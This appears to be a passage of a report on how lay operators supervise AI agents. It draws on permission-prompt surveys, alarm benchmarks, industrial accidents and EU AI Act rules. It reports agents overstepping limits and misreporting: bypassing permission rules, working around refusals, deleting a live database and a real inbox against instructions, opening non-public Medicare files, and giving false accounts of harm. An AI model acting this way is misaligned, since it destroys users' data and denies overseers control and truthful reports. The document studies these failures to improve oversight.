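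Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead intervene when they see something wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise if they are watching. Half of all turns last 45 seconds or less, so watching one is easy. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That is longer than the half hour or so that Bainbridge gave as the limit for attentive watching.

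The record of an interruption also doesn't show why the user interrupted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. About two thirds did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and half because it had changed more than they requested. Only a third mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the extra interruptions may therefore steer the agent toward better work without preventing much harm.

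Interrupting also suits developers better than the manager, because they can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while she can't recall a text message. The difference may also partly reflect which people chose to keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions.

### Damaged files and uninformative approval

Approval records rarely show what happened after a bad approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

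The researchers sorted the causes into three groups, and a report could fall into more than one.

| Where something went wrong | Reports out of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model, such as its permission rules | 218 | A rule forbids the agent's own tool to read a file, so the agent reads it with a typed command |
| The model | 168 | The user asks it to delete the files it created, and it deletes the whole project |
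| The user's review | 105 | The user has switched off the prompts |

In 80 of the 105 reports, actions went ahead on automatic approval. Some users had turned on what developers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), in which the agent acts without asking. They accepted the risk because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Uninformative approval, in which a user approves a prompt that shows a command but not its effect, played a part in 31 reports. In one, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt displayed several chained commands, with error messages for cases that would not arise, and the user had to work out from these that one word would change. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about that editing command, which would have approved later edits to other files. A short prompt can be just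 as obscure. A request to run a familiar installation script looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever someone has put in the script.

At the clinic, the equivalent would be a prompt that reads "Run week_sync?" for an action that would move three patients. Training can't help the manager judge that request, just as it couldn't make up for an incomplete log. If she refused everything she didn't understand, the agent would do little work and somebody would soon tell her to stop.

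Written instructions also failed in ways the user couldn't see. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the instruction from the text the model was working from when it shortened a long session to make room. The manager's rule about patients in pain could disappear this way during a busy day without any notice on her screen, which is another reason to have software enforce such a rule.

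In the reports that included this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, since people do not report what they haven't noticed, and most of the 8% came from security researchers who had staged a theft of passwords or similar secrets. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. In 40% of cases, users could not recover all of their data.

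These figures describe the reports, not agents in general. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and log faults, and nobody knows how many sessions went well for each one that went wrong. Researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. The researchers were also arguing for their own file system, which holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lists the files actually changed or deleted. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents that saw the list undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the held changes. These results do not measure whether a busy user would spot the damage in the list.

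### What practitioners say they do

Surveys can capture people's reasons, which usage records leave out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. None were lay operators. Survey respondents could choose several answers.

| What respondents reported about permission requests | Share of 107 |
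|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Developers gave some of the reasons in interviews. One said they had to click something every ten seconds, which cancelled out the time the agent was meant to save. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. A third said they would read nothing with three hours left before a deadline.

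People probably overstate how careful they are. Almost half of these respondents said they read requests carefully, yet Anthropic's testers missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The respondents and testers were different people, and someone can read a command carefully without seeing the danger in it. But answers also varied with how the researchers asked. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agent does, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who talked about it for half an hour or more, described partial understanding or none.

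In Wu's survey, 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most of the code their agent writes, so care over the finished work evidently carries over little, if at all, to permission prompts. But developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after a change were less likely to approve deletions and other risky actions without close review. Unlike a bare command, the comparison gives them something concrete to check.

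Developers who knew about accidents were not more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Frightening stories presumably don't cause carelessness, and one of Salerno's interviewees reported becoming more cautious because of them. People with demanding projects may hear more stories and also face more prompts. Still, a trainer at the clinic is unlikely to achieve much with an hour of accident stories unless the manager also practises on faulty bookings.

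An agent may continue with a task after its supervisor refuses a request. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the manager refuses an email to all 1,900 patients, the agent might try text messages instead. She has to learn that a refusal covers only one action, and that she should stop the agent if she objects to the whole idea.

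Like the manager, developers have other work to do and a deadline to meet. But they can read a command, so their approval rates are weak evidence of what she would understand. She may become more or less fatigued than a developer, because she will see fewer prompts but may find each one more tiring. Some larger records include people outside software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and many occupations, but it measures whether people accomplished what they set out to do, so an agent that filled the cancelled slot but also moved three other patients would count as a success.

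### Alarm rates in control rooms

Control rooms have a longer record of what happens when one person receives too many signals. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, publishes benchmarks for alarm rates in its guide number 191. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) compared 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants with the benchmarks in the 1999 edition. They filled two gaps in EEMUA's scale, marked with an asterisk in the table.

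| Alarms in ten minutes | In normal operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding* | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with* |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
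| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarms |

The limit of ten alarms after an upset fits what people can physically do. Researchers filmed operators during simulated emergencies and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Earlier work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time. At that workload, each alarm needs about 61 seconds (49 ÷ 0.8), so ten alarms take about ten minutes.

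In the records, about a third of the 37 consoles averaged under one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter were at the manageable level. The average across all consoles was 2.3. During upsets, however, every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 exceeded 100 at least once. A low average is therefore a poor guide to the alarm rate in the few minutes when the operator most needs the alarms.

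An earlier survey by the HSE had found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes. The companies in the later study mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so its result does not show that the industry had halved its alarms. It does show that the target for normal operation is achievable. Reising and Montgomery found no single measure that achieved it, and recommended that plants keep counting their alarms and correcting the worst ones. The IChemE Safety Centre, which chemical engineers run, later published guidance on two such counts in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). One is the number of critical alarms per operator hour, and the other covers standing alarms, which remain active for a long time.

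Most alarm reduction programmes have far to go. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their current number, and companies struggle to do that without leaving operators less aware of the plant's state. The petrochemical plant described earlier cut its alarms by only 26%. EEMUA published the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. The problem has also spread to other industries. Lloyd's Register (2024), which inspects and certifies ships, studied alarm data and interviewed crews at sea because of evidence that crews could not deal with the number of alarms.

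If the clinic's agent asked permission for each of its 100 actions in an eight-hour day, the manager would get about two prompts every ten minutes. That is at the edge of "possibly over-demanding" for a control-room operator, whose whole job is to watch the plant. Her five or six alarms a day are far below the limit. But the benchmarks count true and false alarms alike. On the earlier figures, eleven in twelve of hers are false, so she could meet the EEMUA target and still have good reason to stop believing the alarms.

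### Alarms that need no action in hospitals

In hospital intensive care, machines monitor each patient's heart, breathing and blood, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of these alarms are actionable, meaning that staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or limit harm to the patient. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* repeats an estimate that 80% to 99% of alarms from medical devices need no intervention. The range is broad partly because hospitals use different devices and settings, and because somebody has to judge afterwards whether an alarm mattered.

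Many alarms that need no action are correct. As *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* explains, a patient's blood oxygen may really drop briefly and recover before anyone arrives. A wider range or a short delay might prevent that alarm, but a better sensor would not. At the clinic, an alarm that the agent has moved a patient without approval would also be correct but need no action if the patient had phoned to request the change. By the definition used here, it should be a notification.

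Efforts to reduce hospital alarms have mostly dealt with faulty readings. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review of 69 publications on software and other technical remedies, finds strong evidence that they can help. It also calls for more work on alarms that are correct but need no action, which most of the publications did not address. A programme that removes only false readings could make a ward quieter but still leave staff with most of the needless alarms.

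The clinic can keep the same kind of record on paper. For four weeks, the manager marks each alarm "had to act" or "did not have to act". If she marks 9 of 109 as needing action, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%, which is accurate enough to tell the supplier that the alarm needs a better detector. Her marks would not measure harmful actions that set off no alarm. To estimate those, someone who knows the appointment book has to check a random sample of the agent's other actions. At a rate of about one harmful action in 1,900, the sample would have to be very large to find any.

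## Accident and incident reports

Harmful failures are rare, so months of usage records may contain only a few. Accident investigators start from a failure that did harm and work back to what the operators saw, believed and did. Each case below covers what the operator did not know, what the alarms indicated and what the procedure required. The power station, the refinery and the missile batteries used older automation, while the test car and the agents are AI systems.

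### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling circuit of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, the operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs, and the leak lasted over two hours.

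Emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut this to less than 100. Their training had conditioned them to keep the water in one tank, the pressuriser, at a specified level. That level was rising, so they feared the whole circuit was filling up. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there could rise while the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was above the water for long periods and suffered severe damage.

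*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on the website of the local campaign group TMIA, says the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, or about 320 gallons a minute. That is more than three times the reduced flow from the pumps but less than a third of the full flow. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The rule about the water level worked in normal operation, but the operators needed to know when it stopped applying.

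The alarms at Three Mile Island did little to correct the operators. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Many alarms were lit even on normal days; a shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52.

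The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that water would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. The crew would have had less to diagnose under the symptom-based procedures that the industry adopted later.

The light's defect is easy to reproduce in software. On the clinic's stop-and-recover page, a green box shows the office manager that outgoing texts are on hold. If the supplier makes the box turn green when she presses the button, it shows only that she pressed the button. The box must turn green only when the texting service signals that it has stopped sending.

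### The Milford Haven refinery, 1994

On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units during the morning but kept one running. In that unit, liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas, and broke one of the pipes. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, about five hours after the storm first disrupted the refinery. The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody.

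In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Researchers measured a response time of 49 seconds per alarm in simulated emergencies. At that speed, two people could have dealt with about 27 of the alarms. Training might have made them somewhat faster, but not the ten times faster needed to deal with them all. The rate was also two and a half times the level at which an operator will probably stop using the alarms, according to the benchmarks for control rooms.

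The operators didn't know where the liquid was collecting, and their screens didn't help them find out. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists control panel graphics that lacked the necessary overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The second finding matters more for a lay operator. The alarms were nearly useless by the last 11 minutes, but the crew had already had hours of trouble they couldn't explain. A rule to stop whenever they couldn't explain a problem would have ended the run much earlier.

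That is easier to recommend after an accident than to follow in a running refinery, where a shutdown is expensive and carries its own risks. Skilled operators may also have brought a plant through an upset before, which gives them a reason to try again. The clinic manager risks less by stopping the agent and has less reason to think she can correct it while it runs.

IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends that companies document the operator's response to each alarm and limit alarms to a number one person can monitor. It also recommends a critical high-level alarm on the drum that collects liquid before the flare, so that removal of the liquid starts promptly. An alarm on that drum, which was about to overflow, would have been more useful than most of the 275 alarms.

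### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by Sheridan on which approval and veto are neighbouring steps. At the clinic, a permission prompt requires the manager's approval, while a text that goes out at 1:50 unless the manager holds it gives her only a veto.

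#### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

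Neither the Patriot crew nor the Tornado's crew knew that the aircraft's answering equipment had probably lost power, because some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying without the equipment, but the Tornado's crew could follow it only if they knew the equipment had failed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) also reports that the Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and they had not received one set of the codes used to recognise friendly aircraft.

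The alarm was urgent and named a specific threat, but it was false. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting would have been disastrous if the missile had been real, so the crew had no safe default like the one on Chrome's warning page.

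*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew who shot down the jet followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence counted the rules of engagement among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew were fully trained, but their training did not cover how to identify false alarms.

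#### The American F-18

After the first accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, which prevented it from firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what followed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry into the two accidents.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. Either he did not know they were in this mode, or he forgot what the order would do. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and hit a US Navy F-18.

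The commanders' new safeguard had changed what a familiar order did. Adding a hold to the clinic's outgoing texts has a similar effect, because "Release" then sends every text that has piled up, including the agent's mistakes. The person at the desk has to learn this when the hold is added, since last year's course came before it.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, two of them against friendly aircraft. If the other nine were against real missiles, the system was right 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the clinic's alarm. A high predictive value makes it reasonable to obey most alarms, but obeying any one of them is still risky if acting on a false alarm can kill people.

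#### The training

The Army's board of inquiry blamed training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army taught crews to make decisions in an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a fixed sequence of tasks. A trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about the battle. The general who asked for their help had complained of "absolute trust in automation".

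The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. Hawley and colleagues warn that replaying the surprises of 2003 would not be enough, because the next ones will differ. The Army added similar incidents to its training, but Hawley reports that operators in later tests still made the same sort of errors when events did not follow the script. This fits the spacecraft experiments, in which people learned to distrust only the function that had failed. If the clinic's trainer always plants the same error, a root canal booked into a half-hour slot, the manager will learn to check only root canals.

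Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to produce an entry-level expert. No clinic will give anyone that much training on an agent. But at 1,800 hours a year, the manager has spent almost 20,000 hours at the front desk over eleven years, while her successor may start with none. Her total somewhat overstates her expertise, because Hawley and colleagues also cite research that experience does not make someone an expert without deliberate practice and feedback.

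The board and the British inquiry reached conclusions about the training similar to Hawley's, which supports his diagnosis better than his prediction does. He had warned the Army against automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, an advance warning that most explanations of accidents lack. He reports that a senior specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But this is Hawley's account of his own foresight, and the 1992 version was unpublished until the Army Research Laboratory published the paper after the accidents.

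### The automated test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. The operator had no way of knowing this. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the crash.

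The driver's only alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. At roughly 43 miles an hour, the car covers about four metres in that time, so even an attentive driver could not have reacted. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because it was concerned about false alarms, but the delay also used up time in which a real alarm could have helped. The company had also switched off the carmaker's automatic braking while its own system was driving.

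Uber's procedure required the operator to watch the road and forbade phone use. She knew this, and following the procedure might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators at work but rarely did. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

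The NTSB criticised Uber's change from two operators to one, whereas Skitka's experiment found that pairs missed as much as people working alone. But the jobs differed, because both people in Skitka's pairs monitored the same aid, while Uber's second operator had handled the record-keeping so that the driver could watch the road. A colleague in the next seat may also discourage the driver from watching television. This suggests that a second person at the clinic would be more useful taking calls while the manager checks the agent than watching the same screen.

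### Three incidents with AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who had run software companies but was not a professional programmer, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and describing the project in public posts. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

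Lemkin did not know that his instruction was only text for the model to read, and that nothing in the software enforced it. No alarm warned him before the deletion. Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate the development database from the live one, a safeguard that Lemkin could not have created by writing clearer instructions.

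Yan recounts a similar case, in which a safety researcher had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit, and that intervention may come too late once an agent is running.

This brief, second-hand account does not explain why the stop failed. The agent may have lost the instruction when the software shortened the conversation, as happened in 28 of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. It may also have read her new message only after finishing what it was doing. The cause matters to whoever repairs the software, but in either case the researcher needed a stop control that did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

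In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of it only in August, one to three months later. In the time budget used earlier, noticing alone took longer than the time available before harm, because the agent had already opened the files. If there were any alarms, none reached anyone who could act while it was happening.

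### Whether more knowledge would have helped

The researcher and OpenAI's staff knew far more about AI than any lay operator will learn from a course, so their incidents count against the idea that general AI literacy is enough. They do not show that it is useless, because experts use agents more than other people do and may give them wider access, which creates more opportunities for accidents. The press is also more likely to report that a safety researcher lost her email than that an office manager did, because it makes a better story.

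It might have helped Lemkin to know that an agent told to "ask me first" can still act without asking. An operator can learn this in one sentence, but the researcher presumably knew it in principle and relied on the instruction anyway, much as Skitka's students followed advice that contradicted a gauge they knew to be accurate. The lesson is more likely to work if it leads straight to an action, such as checking the settings before connecting a real mailbox to make sure the agent has no permission to delete.

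The older cases also differ in how much training could have done.

| Case | What training might have added | What would still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The pressuriser can fill while the reactor loses water | The light would still have misled the crew about the valve |
| Milford Haven | When to give up and shut the unit down | Two people could not have handled 275 alarms in 11 minutes |
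| Tornado | What a false alarm looks like | The crew had a minute, only a radio relay to headquarters and no reply from the aircraft |
| F-18 | In automatic mode, "ready" means "fire" | The radar would still have reported a missile that did not exist |
| Tempe | Practice with obstacles the car fails to recognise | The alarm came too late, and nobody was checking whether she watched the road |

The case for training is strongest at Three Mile Island, where the operators' own action turned a leak into a damaged core, and weakest in the last minutes at Milford Haven. In four cases, operators acted on a false account of the system's state: the valve light at Three Mile Island, the valve position at the refinery, the missing reply from the Tornado and the Replit agent's claim about the data. Bainbridge's argument that somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails applies to all four. A course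 can tell the manager which displays come from the agent and which from an independent source, but only the supplier can provide that source.

### Hindsight and blame

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the missile that hit the F-18, because the available evidence would have justified an abort. Hawley called this hindsight bias and considered the reprimand unwarranted. He doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F-18 and thinks they did what they had been trained to do.

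To guard against hindsight, investigators can ask what other people with the same training would have done. For Three Mile Island, an earlier incident provides unusually good evidence. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious followed. Two crews at different stations made the same mistake, so the character of either crew is unlikely to explain it.

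Evidence recorded before an accident is another check, because knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced it. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger. Nobody passed these warnings on to the power stations in time. The President's Commission also calculated from a 1974 safety study that the American industry, after more than 400 reactor-years of operation, should have expected an accident of this kind.

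Reports also leave out most successes. Suppose 100 crews face a stuck valve and a misleading light, and 95 notice the falling pressure and close the backup valve. Investigators would write up the other five, so readers would find a misled crew in every report and could not learn that the failure rate was 5%. The harmless event at Davis-Besse is on record because two organisations investigated it, but even that record did not reach the people who needed it.

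A condition present during an accident may have been just as common on ordinary days. The control room at Three Mile Island always had at least 52 alarms lit, and for most of that time the reactor came to no harm. The clutter probably made the accident more likely, but we can't tell from one accident by how much. The experiments and alarm counts in earlier sections are better suited to estimating the effect.

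Investigators can reconstruct only what somebody happened to record. At Three Mile Island, much of the useful data came from an extra recorder that the manufacturer had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed. The alarm printer jammed and lost part of its record. An agent's own account is an even worse record, as Lemkin found when he asked about restoring his data. After an incident at the clinic, the owner should check the mail server, the appointment book and the card statement before considering the agent's explanation.

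Blame tends to fall on the person who acted last. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Herzberg's death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule, and the NTSB was right to cite her conduct. But punishing her does not fix the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking or the failure to review recordings, and the next operator could have faced the same problems.

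Blame also discourages people from reporting the small failures that precede a large one, and so does ignoring their reports. After an incident in April 1978, an operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about the control room, and the company changed nothing.

The clinic can keep better records than most accident files by including errors the manager caught before they did harm. Each time she corrects or stops the agent, she could write one line on what she noticed, what the screen showed, what instruction she found on the page and whether any harm followed. An entry might read: "Tuesday, root canal in a half-hour slot. No alarm. Not on the page. Moved it before the patient knew." The owner should thank her for unnecessary stops as well. If he only asks why an email was late, she will no longer record them and may hesitate to stop the agent next time.

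## Competence requirements and tests set by regulators

Regulators have to decide what an operator should know before anything goes wrong. Their rules are based on expert judgement, not on evidence that people who comply make fewer mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act and the rules for drone pilots deal mainly with people's competence. American medical device rules instead have the manufacturer test the product by watching ordinary users try it.

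### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. It imposes duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one at work. If the dental clinic were in the EU, the company that sells the agent would be the provider and the clinic the deployer. Three of the Act's articles concern the competence of the people who use or supervise AI systems.

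| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Which systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of their staff | All | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers | Give the job of oversight to competent people | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

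#### How Article 4 changed

Under the original Article 4, providers and deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, according to an earlier European Commission page. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the article in July 2026 and made four changes:

- Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.
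- A new sentence states that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.
- The Commission and the member states must help them, especially smaller companies, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.
- The European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

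Employers must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. But compliance now depends on the employer's effort, regardless of how much the staff learn. If the clinic's owner sends the office manager on a suitable course, he has probably complied even if she remembers none of it.

According to the law's preamble, the change was made because strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and added to the costs of smaller ones. The preamble cites no evidence that training had failed to make anyone safer.

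#### Guidance on complying

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, says that Article 4 does not require employers to test or otherwise measure employees' knowledge. Nobody needs a certificate, and an internal record of training is enough. The Commission wrote this about the older, stricter wording of Article 4, but Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reaches the same conclusion about the new wording in its *AI literacy*. It still advises employers to keep good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if someone suffers harm.

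Some of the Commission's advice fits the experiments. It warns that asking staff to read the instructions may be ineffective and insufficient, and that people who use a chatbot to write advertisements should know that it can invent facts. The Commission also normally counts people with a degree or experience in AI development as AI-literate without further action, though it says this depends on the tool and the qualification. This view is harder to defend, because in the experiments with AI agents and AI advice, knowledge of the work protected people better than familiarity with the tool, so a software engineer at the front desk might satisfy the Commission and still miss a wrong booking.

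The Bundesnetzagentur suggests building AI literacy in three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including terms and history, then the technology their organisation uses and its particular risks, and finally they train for their own role. A large company may have time for all three stages, but the clinic has half a day. In Kieras's switch-panel experiment, adding the background story to a map of the controls gave no measurable benefit. The manager should therefore start with training for her own role and leave the history of AI until last, or skip it if time runs out.

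Employers can also get ideas from more than 40 examples of training that the European Commission has collected from companies and public bodies. The Commission checks the contributions for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate the training, and the collection does not show which courses help people catch errors. Copying an example does not automatically count as compliance.

#### Who the rules leave out

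Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover only high-risk systems. They will apply to sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

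An agent that books appointments and orders gloves is unlikely to be high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. If the agent is not, the clinic would have to comply with Article 4 but not with the stricter rules on oversight, even though the agent can email 1,900 patients. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, and the Commission considers the Act's general definitions sufficient to cover them.

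Someone who gives an agent access to a private mailbox at home has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act. The redline in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment kept the exemption for purely personal, non-professional use. Nobody has to train that person, so their safety depends on how the supplier designed the product.

### Competence to oversee a high-risk system

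The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
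5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers most of the six tasks of a lay operator, apart from setting the goal and reporting what went wrong. The fifth item, being able to stop the system in a safe state, matters most for an AI agent. A stop button that leaves an appointment half moved would not meet it. The Act gives this duty to the provider, who is the one able to build the safe state.

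However, the article sets no measurable standard for any of the five. It doesn't specify how many faults an overseer should notice or how much time she should have to act.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Including authority is valuable because training cannot supply it. But the word "necessary" leaves deployers to decide how much competence is enough, and they can easily conclude that their existing staff have it.

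For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border work. Separate checks may work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's experiment, because neither person can leave the checking to the other, but Skitka did not test separate checks.

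### Why awareness of automation bias is not enough

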